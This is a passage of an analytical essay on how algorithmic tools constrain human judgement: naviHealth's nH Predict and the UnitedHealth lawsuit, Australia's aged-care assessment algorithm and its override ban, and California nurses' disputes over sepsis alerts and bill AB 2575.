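The spokesperson said that naviHealth based the target on company-wide data, did not apply it to individual patients' care and never used it alone to judge an employee. If a coordinator missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons. Lynch remembered it as a personal instruction, first to stay under 3 percent and then under 1. The presentation also included a monthly breakdown of coordinators' results against the target, so managers were clearly tracking more than the company-wide result.

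Conflict over the predictions began before the 1 percent target. In internal messages from 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that medical directors had cut off patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. When staff complained about one doctor, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told STAT it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained medical directors to read the whole file.

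If the supervisor was right, the algorithm may have weakened the real authority that Aghion and Tirole expect a better-informed worker to have. A doctor who hadn't read the coordinator's notes could still use the predicted date.

When coordinators repeatedly sought longer stays, supervisors questioned them and asked whether they needed retraining. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The nursing home's rehabilitation director said that would be unsafe. Lynch thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support a longer stay for him, so the manager may have been right about payment.

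Managers also watched how often patients appealed. Lynch said her supervisor told her her numbers were too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. The company said it asked for reasons so it could resolve problems. Another former coordinator refused to ask patients why they appealed because she thought the question was "almost like a threat".

Several former employees found nH Predict helpful for understanding what patients were likely to need, but they resented having to meet the dates it predicted. Although a medical director made the final decision, these employees faced the families, some of whom screamed at Lynch.

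This was a soft mandate, because coordinators could still ask for more time and, according to UnitedHealth, could even authorise it themselves. But a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week had to weigh that judgement against her own performance results, and a week added for good reasons looked the same in a review as one added by mistake. Police managers in Los Angeles also counted compliance, but their department gained no income when an officer visited a box. UnitedHealth saved money whenever a coordinator accepted an earlier discharge, so it had less reason to find out whether coordinators who objected were right.

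### The case for a target

There were sound reasons to limit nursing-home stays. For decades, nursing homes had earned high profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and they sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A coordinator who meets a frightened patient may agree to extra days out of sympathy, and a comparison with similar patients can show when her decisions are unusual. One former coordinator who felt pressure to meet the predicted dates still supported the algorithm because its purpose was to get people home sooner.

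Patrick Conway, who ran the part of UnitedHealth that oversaw naviHealth, reported with colleagues in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent on each episode of care. STAT estimated that UnitedHealth saved at least several hundred million dollars a year. The approach reduced spending, but these figures don't measure whether patients recovered as well. The length of past stays also doesn't measure how much care people needed. The health researcher Ziad Obermeyer pointed out that some patients in the database may have left because they could not afford to stay. Others may have stayed too long because the nursing home earned more by keeping them.

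The company could have used the predictions to pick out unusual cases for a second opinion, without setting a target for the total. That would have addressed unnecessary stays and left coordinators free to support a long stay when the records justified it.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

News reports and social media posts often say nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The figure comes from the *Class Action Complaint*, which alleges that patients or their representatives win more than 90 percent of appeals against refusals of payment. The plaintiffs made this claim "upon information and belief", which means they believed it but had not yet proved it.

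Even if the figure is correct, it covers only the refusals that patients appealed. Suppose the algorithm makes 1,000 predictions, the insurer refuses further payment in 200 of those cases, and 20 patients appeal. If 18 win, the reversal rate is 90 percent, but those 18 cases are 9 percent of the refusals and less than 2 percent of the predictions. The 180 refusals that nobody appealed might all have been right, or all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, which could have the opposite effect.

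A reversal also doesn't prove that the prediction was inaccurate. The patient's condition may have changed, or the nursing home may have sent better records. An estimate of 17 days for someone who needed 18 would be very accurate, but stopping payment on day 17 would still be wrong.

The complaint's other well-known figure, that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. For Medicare Advantage, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an article by a critic of the insurance industry, reports that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of refusals to authorise care in advance, and that more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. These figures suggest that insurers wrongly refuse a lot of care, but they cover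 all insurers and many kinds of treatment, so they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy either.

Patients who won an appeal sometimes got only a few more days of coverage. A former coordinator told STAT that as soon as a patient won, her supervisor had her request new medical records to restart the review. The company said that a second refusal could follow because an obstacle to the patient going home had been removed, or because the company disagreed with the contractor.

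### Medicare's rules, the Senate and the lawsuit

Medicare's rules require individual coverage decisions. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a court held that nursing-home patients have a right to be assessed on the facts of their own case, and that the federal government could not let its contractors deny Medicare claims under unauthorised blanket rules. Regulations that took effect in January 2024 apply the same principle to software. According to STAT, Medicare officials said that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first.

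These rules cover the reasons for refusing payment. A staff target affects an earlier stage, when coordinators decide which cases to refer and how hard to argue for more time. An insurer could therefore record an individual medical reason for every refusal and still pressure its coordinators to meet the target.

Two months before the regulations took effect, naviHealth relaxed a separate set of restrictions. Staff who reviewed requests for nursing-home care in advance had not been allowed to approve most requests for certain groups, including people who already lived in a nursing home. They had to send these cases to a medical director, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. The company said it didn't know its refusal rates and that the change followed an internal review, not pressure from the government. The current employee said managers then asked staff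 to log approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. "I'm not doing it," the employee told STAT. A company spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction.

In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published a report on its investigation of refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the report found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the Senate staff's finding, not a court ruling. The finding doesn't show how much of the increase the algorithm caused, because naviHealth took over the review process at the same time. The 1 percent target came years later, so it cannot explain the initial rise.

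The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days. Potter reports that his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, which the company denies. Humana faces a similar lawsuit.

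In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members paid too much for their insurance.

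No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs are right. In May 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, set a deadline of 31 December for asking the court to treat the case as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September she let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*).

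The case may still produce better evidence about how naviHealth treated its staff. UnitedHealth Group objected to handing over coordinators' performance measures, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse care. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed and ordered the company to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. These could show whether managers punished people for missing the target, although a UnitedHealth director said in a sworn statement that personnel files generally leave out informal reprimands and managers' notes, and may record a dismissal only as "involuntary".

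## Aged-care assessors in Australia who cannot change the result

naviHealth's coordinators could seek a longer stay than the algorithm predicted if they were willing to risk missing a target. Australian aged-care assessors have no such choice about home care. Since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and a programme called Support at Home took effect, they have had to accept whichever of eight funding levels the Integrated Assessment Tool returns. After a year of objections from assessors, older people and politicians, the government has made it easier to correct an assessor's answers and has promised a review route for exceptional cases. It has not let assessors change a result.

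### From interview to funding level

In December 2024 the health department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that employ the assessors, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

Much of an assessor's work consists of filling in a long form. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* describes the process:

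1. The assessor obtains consent and asks about medicines, physical abilities, memory, mood, social contact and safety at home. Some answers bring up further questions. If someone has trouble with incontinence, for example, the software can offer a standard questionnaire about it.
2. Once every compulsory question has an answer, the assessor finalises the form, which locks it.
3. The algorithm calculates a result, which appears on the screen with two buttons, "accept" and "override".
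4. The assessor accepts the result, completes a support plan and sends the case to an assessment delegate.
5. The delegate, who has the legal power to decide, approves the funding level or returns the case.

Greg Pugh of the health department told a Senate hearing that about 24 percent of assessments take place by phone, The Medical Republic reported. An assessor on the phone can't see how someone gets out of a chair, so the algorithm's result and any human judgement are both based on less information.

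Officials described the calculation's three layers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first is based on what the person can do, the second on how well their needs are already being met, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. For example, if a man can't shower alone, his need counts differently when his wife helps him every morning, and another problem might then raise his level. A separate algorithm determines how urgent his case is.

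HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence. This fairly describes the first two layers, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out. The third uses regression equations, which give each answer a weight estimated from data and add up the results. Regression is an old and fairly simple technique, but the equations are not in the Rules, so people can't work out their own level even by reading the Rules closely.

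Publishing the equations would let outside experts check them, but an assessor who thought a result was wrong would still have to accept it.

### A ban that the software does not enforce

Assessors can still use the override button to select a different level of ongoing home support, choose a reason and save the change. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells assessors that they must not do this and tells delegates not to approve it. The hard mandate therefore depends on the law and the delegate, and an override has no effect unless the delegate approves it against the department's instructions.

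Assessors also cannot override the algorithm to give ongoing home support to someone it finds ineligible. They can recommend a short restorative programme for someone with a funding level, for instance to prevent or delay a need for ongoing services, but not for someone whom the algorithm has placed in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme.

If a reassessment gives someone a lower funding level than they already have, the assessor has to recommend the existing level. An algorithm that underestimates needs is therefore more dangerous for new applicants, and for people whose health has worsened, than for those whose needs have stayed the same.

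### How assessors lost the override

Developers began work on the tool in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the results. A three-month national trial followed in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

The consulting firm Taylor Fry then reviewed the trial data for the department. It mainly assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. The review did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding.

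The government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to evidence at the Senate hearing. About a year later, in May 2025, guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, HelloCare reported. The department released the manual containing the new restriction on 31 October, the day before it took effect. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department presented the change as a clarification, although it reversed the May guidance.

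Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a betrayal of what the group had meant to build, according to HelloCare (2026). Aged Care Guide reported that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The late announcement may itself have caused some of the resentment, because people who expect to have the final say and then lose it at a day's notice have more reason to feel wronged than people who never expected it.

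### The government's case

The department's main argument, which Pugh put to senators, is about consistency. An override would bring back some of the old variation between regions and assessors.

The department also has a limited budget to protect. Pugh said that discretion had led assessors to give some people more than they needed, and cited $4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the previous programme. The unspent money is weaker evidence than it appears, because while some clients may have had too much funding, others may have been unable to find a care worker or may have been saving for a bad year. Lower funding would reduce the surplus in all these cases, but would correct a mistake only where clients had been given too much.

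Officials deny that the ban removes clinical judgement. Assessors still decide how to ask a question, which of the 11 standard questionnaires to use and what to record. Julia Atkinson, another official, told the hearing that the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the entries described the person accurately. She said the delegate's job was to provide "a point of check and balance".

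Assessors who used to decide how much help a person needed now certify that the form is correct, which is still real work. The delegate has formal authority over the funding level but almost no real authority, because the law requires delegates to apply criteria that other people have written. Officials at the hearing couldn't say how often delegates had challenged a result.

### What the written notes are for

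Assessors can type comments into free-text boxes, and assessors in the trials told the department that they valued these boxes. The algorithm doesn't use the comments. When Senator David Pocock asked how important the comments could be if they had no bearing on the level of care, Atkinson replied that they helped the assessor write the support plan.

The notes can therefore influence how an older person spends the money, but not how much they receive. Suppose an assessor writes that a woman has stopped cooking since she left a pan on the stove and started a fire. The note might lead the support plan to include delivered meals, but it won't increase her funding unless the same fact also fits a scored question.

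Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect less detailed notes when assessors cannot change the result, although they still need good notes for the support plan. Nobody has published a comparison of assessors' notes before and after the ban on changing results.

Assessors can also end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a result they had no power to change. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accused the department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool and then holding them responsible for its mistakes. Blaming the assessor is reasonable when an entry is wrong, for example when an assessor records that a man walks unaided although he holds on to the furniture. But the department can also blame assessors when every entry is right and the formula gives them too little weight.

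### What assessors reported

Mark Aitken, who worked in the sector for 16 years, said he disagreed with the tool eight times out of ten, according to The Guardian's *Algorithm-based tool for home support funding is ‘cruel’ and ‘inhumane’*. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reported that other assessors described feeling "handcuffed". Along with the assessor who resigned in protest and those who spoke of "Russian roulette", these accounts are good evidence that some experienced staff strongly resented the ban.

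Assessors' disagreements with the algorithm are poor evidence of how often it is wrong. There are eight funding levels, and an assessor who always preferred one level higher than the algorithm's would disagree with it almost every time. That could mean the algorithm is too strict or the assessor too generous. Aitken's figure also comes from one person's recollection, with no record of the level the assessor chose before seeing the result.

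Much of the public criticism came from people who don't do assessments. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of someone with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. In *Crossbench to Rae* (2026), members of parliament told the aged-care minister that constituents across their electorates had reported problems with the assessment system. Aged Care Insite quoted Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, as saying the tool was "consistently under-assessing older Australians". Individual complaints can't establish Ruston's claim, which is about the tool's overall results.

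Providers have experience of the system too, as well as an interest in it, since clients with higher funding can buy more services.

### How often the results are wrong

Nobody has published an error rate for the tool. The best available figures come from internal reviews, which older people can request when they disagree with a decision. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025. It had finalised 181 and reached a different decision in 24 of them, or 13 percent.

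A larger set of outcomes, reported by Aged Care Guide, looks much worse for the original decisions.

| Outcome of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Reviewer changed it or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Applicant withdrew the request | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or changed, or 59 percent. Neither 24 nor 59 percent is the tool's error rate because, as with naviHealth's appeals, the people who ask for a review may not be typical. The requests are also few compared with the more than 200,000 assessments that the system completed in 2024–25.

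The reviews may also miss the kind of error assessors complain about most. The department reads the law as allowing no ongoing level other than the one the algorithm returns. If reviewers have to follow the same rules, they can correct a wrong or missing answer but can't decide that the formula undervalues a need. A review would then succeed only if somebody had filled in the form badly, so a failed review wouldn't show that the level was right.

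Critics have reasons to suspect the formula as well. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent (invented assumptions), the chance that all 11 were right would be

0.95¹¹ = 0.57.

This overstates the problem for most people. Assessors use only the questionnaires each case needs, and with three questionnaires the figure is 86 percent. A small error also won't matter unless it moves someone from one level to another. It is harder to answer the article's other objection, that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people will need or what happens to them.

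The trial data had gaps too. Taylor Fry found that fewer than 3 percent of participants had completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Very few completed the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important. It is unclear whether the algorithm handles dementia as well as it handles physical problems such as a bad hip. According to Open Forum's article, it may underestimate cognitive needs.

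The department replies that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments, while Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before the launch. Both can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for the formula, which is different from testing whether the finished formula gives people the right funding.

A fairly cheap study could directly measure what share of overrides would be correct. Assessors would record the level they would choose before seeing the result, and a panel of clinicians would then review a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which level came from the assessor and which from the algorithm.

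### Editing the answers

The dispute reached the House of Representatives on 9 February 2026, when Monique Ryan, an independent member, asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The phrase recalled Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. A bill that Ruston introduced to restore the override passed the Senate despite opposition from the governing Labor Party, and the minister, Sam Rae, promised a separate form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill then stalled in the House, where Labor has a majority.

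The department made its own change on 29 June. Until then, assessors couldn't reopen a form after finalising it, even if they noticed a mistake. Now the delegate can return the form, the assessor can amend the answers, and the algorithm calculates a new result. The delegate sees both results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround" that saved the department from admitting a problem.

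Editing an answer and overriding a result solve different problems. Suppose an assessor records that a woman showers without help, then learns that she does so only when her daughter stands outside the door. Correcting the entry might raise her from level 3 to level 4 without an override. But if every answer is accurate and the assessor still thinks level 3 is too low for someone with her combination of problems, the assessor has to either accept that level or enter something false to raise it.

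The new function could make that temptation stronger, because an assessor may learn which changes move a person up a level. In the same month, the department began to show assessors more about how their answers affect the classification. This should help them fill in the form properly, but it would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate it. Assessors have less reason to manipulate it than the Wisconsin caseworkers who raised ratings under pressure from foster parents, but they may feel just as sorry for a client. The delegate sees both results, which offers some protection, since a jump of two levels after a small edit would look odd. There is no published evidence that Australian assessors have falsified answers.

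The editing function also lets the delegate decide whether to reopen a finalised assessment, so an assessor who spots her own mistake has to persuade the delegate to send the form back.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the Senate's

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported it (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). On 6 October, shortly before the investigation ended, the department published information about the classification algorithm.

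The Ombudsman found in a report on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes. The public still couldn't see how an assessor's answers turned into a result, and the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department explained more. A department official had written a year earlier that it was not a black box, because experts could examine it. The official and the Ombudsman used the term differently, since a formula can be simple enough to check and still be opaque to people who have never seen it. The Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that the October release would let outsiders reproduce a result.

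The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The investigation did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right, so it doesn't settle the argument between Ruston and the department about under-assessment. But the Ombudsman noted that the trials the department relied on had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

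In November, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee reached a similar conclusion about the override. It had begun its inquiry into Support at Home a year earlier, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry*. Its interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted an immediate change to the law and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care.

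The algorithm is unlikely to be the only cause of those delays. In October 2025, before the ban took effect, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to ANAO. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, rising prices and the structure of the fees older people pay, and says these together often speed up a person's decline. Restoring the override would not fix most of these problems.

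The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The remedies differ in who could make changes and what they could change.

| Remedy | What it can change | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing function, since June 2026 | The answers | The assessor, after the delegate returns the form |
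| Exceptional-circumstances route, expected January 2027 | Decisions in a limited set of complex cases | Probably someone above the assessor |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The result | The delegate |
| Bill passed by the Senate | The result | Qualified assessors |

The Ombudsman's proposal would let a delegate replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The delegate works mainly from the file, so the assessor who did the interview would have to argue in writing for a change, and her free-text notes would again matter to the funding level. Her influence would resemble that of a call screener in Allegheny County, where a supervisor makes the decision but relies on the screener's report.

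The government has a reasonable objection to the second part of that test. More help would be in the interests of almost any frail person, so a delegate could justify raising nearly everyone's result. "Clinically inappropriate" is narrower and easier to check. A law could use that criterion alone and require a written reason, and the department could publish how often each organisation overrides the tool and in which direction. This would turn the hard mandate into a soft one without bringing back the old variation between regions.

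The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to its own narrower process for complex cases. If only rare cases qualify for that process, it could help someone with an unusual disease but not the much larger number of people whose level is slightly too low.

### What assessors gained and lost

Individual assessors lost the power to set a funding level and have not recovered it, but they had more influence as a group. Their accounts put the ban in the national news, and the Ombudsman's investigation, the editing function and the promised review all followed within months. Assessors knew things the department's figures did not show, such as how often they would have chosen differently, and they could describe particular people the tool seemed to have failed.

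The assessors weren't acting alone, so it is hard to say how much of this was their doing. Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter asking for human oversight, older people filed hundreds of review requests, and the opposition had its own reasons to embarrass the government. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. The assessors added evidence that professionals, not only disappointed applicants, thought the results were wrong. That would have been harder to dismiss than a complaint from a family that wanted more money.

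Assessors took some risk by speaking out, because their employers depend on government contracts. This may be why several of the most detailed accounts come from people who had resigned. Leaving freed them to talk, but it also left fewer experienced assessors to do the assessment interviews.

The effect of the override ban on assessors' bargaining position is unknown. Employers can already use assessors without clinical qualifications for simpler home-support assessments if a clinical supervisor covers certain questions. The ban might make it easier to rely on these assessors, since nobody has to judge whether the final level is right. But only clinical assessors can do the comprehensive assessments, and the department stresses that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it", which is an argument for keeping skilled people. Reports of resignations describe individuals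 and give no turnover rate for the workforce or comparison with the years before the ban.

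## Hospital nurses and the dispute over a legal right to override

American hospital nurses, unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, can usually object to an algorithm's recommendation, but they may need a doctor's approval to override it and may face discipline if they are wrong. In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, which would have stopped employers from punishing health workers for overriding a clinical decision support system (software that gives alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The same day he signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals to preserve clinicians' judgement but doesn't specifically protect clinicians who use it.

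### From a sepsis alert to a decision at the bedside

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that can damage organs and kill. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes, so hospitals use software to check patients' records for combinations that suggest sepsis. Some systems apply simple rules about temperature, pulse and blood counts, while others use machine learning.

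When an alert appears on a nurse's screen, the hospital's protocol usually determines what happens next. Typical steps are blood tests, antibiotics and, for patients with very low blood pressure, fluid through a drip. The standard amount is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kilograms. Nurses often begin the first steps under standing instructions that doctors have approved. A doctor can cancel the protocol, but a nurse usually can't do so alone.

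Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert she was sure was wrong. Her patient had leukaemia, which can change white blood cell counts much as an infection does. Beebe could override the alert if a doctor agreed, but she could face discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood, although this carried a small risk of infection and could add to the bill.

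Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described a more dangerous case to the Associated Press in 2025. The computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of fluid immediately. Hart discovered that the patient was on dialysis, and people with failing kidneys can't easily get rid of so much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who said to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only after a nearby doctor stepped in.

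Beebe thought the alert was wrong, whereas Hart objected to the treatment it triggered. A perfectly accurate sepsis model would not have solved Hart's problem, but a protocol that required staff to check for kidney failure might have. Both accounts come from nurses who spoke to journalists, so they are good evidence of how a protocol can constrain a nurse, but not of how often it does so wrongly.

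### Why hospitals want nurses to act on alerts

Sepsis alerts can be worth following even if most of them are false. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model from the medical-records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Of the alerts, 12 percent concerned patients who had sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic has since revised the model.

With alerts like these, a nurse who dismissed all of them would be right 88 times in 100. But suppose that missing a case of sepsis does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test (an invented figure). Dismissing 100 alerts would avoid 88 units of harm and cause 12 × 20 = 240. By the break-even rule for overrides, a nurse's dismissals would have to be right more than

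20 ÷ (20 + 1) = 95 percent

of the time to be worth allowing. An experienced nurse might manage this by being selective. If she dismissed only the 30 least convincing alerts and was right about 29 of them, she would avoid 29 units of harm and cause 20.

The calculation is different for a treatment that can do serious harm, such as several litres of fluid for someone on dialysis. Evidence from New York, which requires hospitals to have sepsis protocols, also supports treating the steps of sepsis care differently. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017), Seymour and colleagues studied about 49,000 patients. Each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with about 4 percent higher odds of death, but taking longer to complete the fluids had no clear link with survival. A hospital could therefore require quick tests after every alert but let the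 staff who can see the patient decide on fluids.

Alerts may also help when nurses are free to dismiss them. At two emergency departments in San Diego, a machine-learning model sent alerts to nurses, who could respond that they didn't suspect an infection. Boussina and colleagues (2024) estimated that the in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the departments introduced the model. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall.

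Staff can sometimes spot a mistake that a model's accuracy figures don't show. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a model trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients. The model recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients because they had died less often than other patients, but this was due to the extra care hospitals automatically gave them. Testing revealed the problem, but if the model had been used on a ward, any experienced nurse would have had good reason to override it.

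### What nurses gained at Duke

A sepsis algorithm gave some nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina a larger role. The hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system for its emergency department, in 2018. Nurses from the rapid response team, who normally respond when a patient's condition suddenly worsens, monitored the system's predictions on a tablet. When the system rated a patient as high-risk, a nurse looked at the patient's record and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to start treatment. The nurse then tracked whether the patient received each step of the treatment.

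Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied the system with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020) they describe how much of its success depended on the nurses. A doctor in a crowded emergency department might resent a call from a nurse who had never seen the patient, particularly since nurses don't usually tell doctors whom to check. The nurses learned when to call, what information to have ready and how to phrase a warning so it didn't sound like an accusation. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", the term Saxena and Guha also used for the extra work of Wisconsin's caseworkers.

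The Duke nurses gained some authority in practice, because they stood between the prediction and the doctor and could add context that the model lacked, but they gained no formal authority, since the doctor still decided. Others could easily overlook much of the nurses' new work, which would make it hard to use in an argument for better pay. Still, Duke used the nurses' judgement to interpret the alerts, while Beebe's hospital required her to get a doctor's approval before acting on her own judgement.

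### Blame for following and for overriding

Nurses can be blamed whether they follow an alert or override it. If they follow an incorrect alert and a patient suffers, a manager or lawyer can argue that a competent nurse would have noticed the mistake. Overriding a correct alert means they have ignored a warning that is now in the patient's record. Liz Ortega, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, called this a "double bind" in an interview for Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*. She said nurses had told her that their bosses expected them to follow the output.

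An unnecessary blood test prompted by an alert rarely leads to an investigation, but a death after a nurse dismissed an alert probably will. This gives a nurse who wants to protect her job a reason to comply even when she is fairly sure the alert is wrong.

There is little evidence about how many nurses feel this pressure. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet by the union that co-sponsored the bill, warns that workers may fear discipline or heavier workloads if they depart from automated guidance, but it does not report how many nurses employers have punished. One of its sources is a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, an affiliated national union.

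More than 2,300 nurses answered that survey. Half said their employers used algorithms to rate how much care patients needed, and about two-thirds of this group said the ratings didn't match their own assessments. The respondents were not a random sample of American nurses, and those with a complaint about AI had more reason to answer. Many of the ratings affect staffing rather than treatment. A hospital that underestimates how sick its patients are may put too few nurses on a ward, so nurses have a personal as well as a professional interest in the ratings. The survey supports the claim that disagreement is common among union nurses, but it can't establish whether their assessments or the algorithms' ratings were correct.

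### What AB 2575 would have changed

One of the two main parts of the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker "based solely" on the worker's decision to override or rely on a clinical decision support system. It covered anyone providing direct patient care who used professional judgement within their scope of practice (the work their profession allows them to do). A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate, order temporary relief, fine the employer or go to court.

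Protecting reliance as well as overrides addressed both sides of the double bind. But the word "solely" would have given employers a lot of latitude. A hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for an override could also have cited her late paperwork, and the commissioner would have had to work out which reason was genuine.

Scope of practice also matters, because a nurse generally can't cancel a doctor's order. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses' scope includes alerting doctors and the hospital when something may harm a patient. An override by someone in Hart's position might therefore mean holding back the fluids and calling a doctor, not choosing a different treatment.

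Under AB 2575, workers would still have had to follow their employer's written procedures, but a rule against overriding the software would not have counted as one. In effect, the bill would have stopped hospitals from using discipline to enforce a hard mandate. Some rules would have been difficult to classify. A protocol that requires a blood test after every sepsis alert is a written procedure, but it also requires the nurse to accept the software's output. Hospitals and unions would probably have disagreed about whether to treat such a protocol as a procedure or as a ban on overrides.

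The bill's other main part concerned lawsuits by injured patients. AB 2575 would have barred companies that sell a faulty system, and hospitals that use one, from arguing that a nurse's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that legally releases an earlier wrongdoer from liability. California already bars the opposite defence, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

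Developers and hospitals could still have argued that the nurse was partly to blame. If a system had recommended ten times the right dose and a tired nurse had given it, the developer couldn't have avoided liability entirely by saying that she should have noticed, but a jury could have assigned her part of the fault. Developers could also have shown evidence that they took reasonable precautions, such as warning hospitals about the system's limits.

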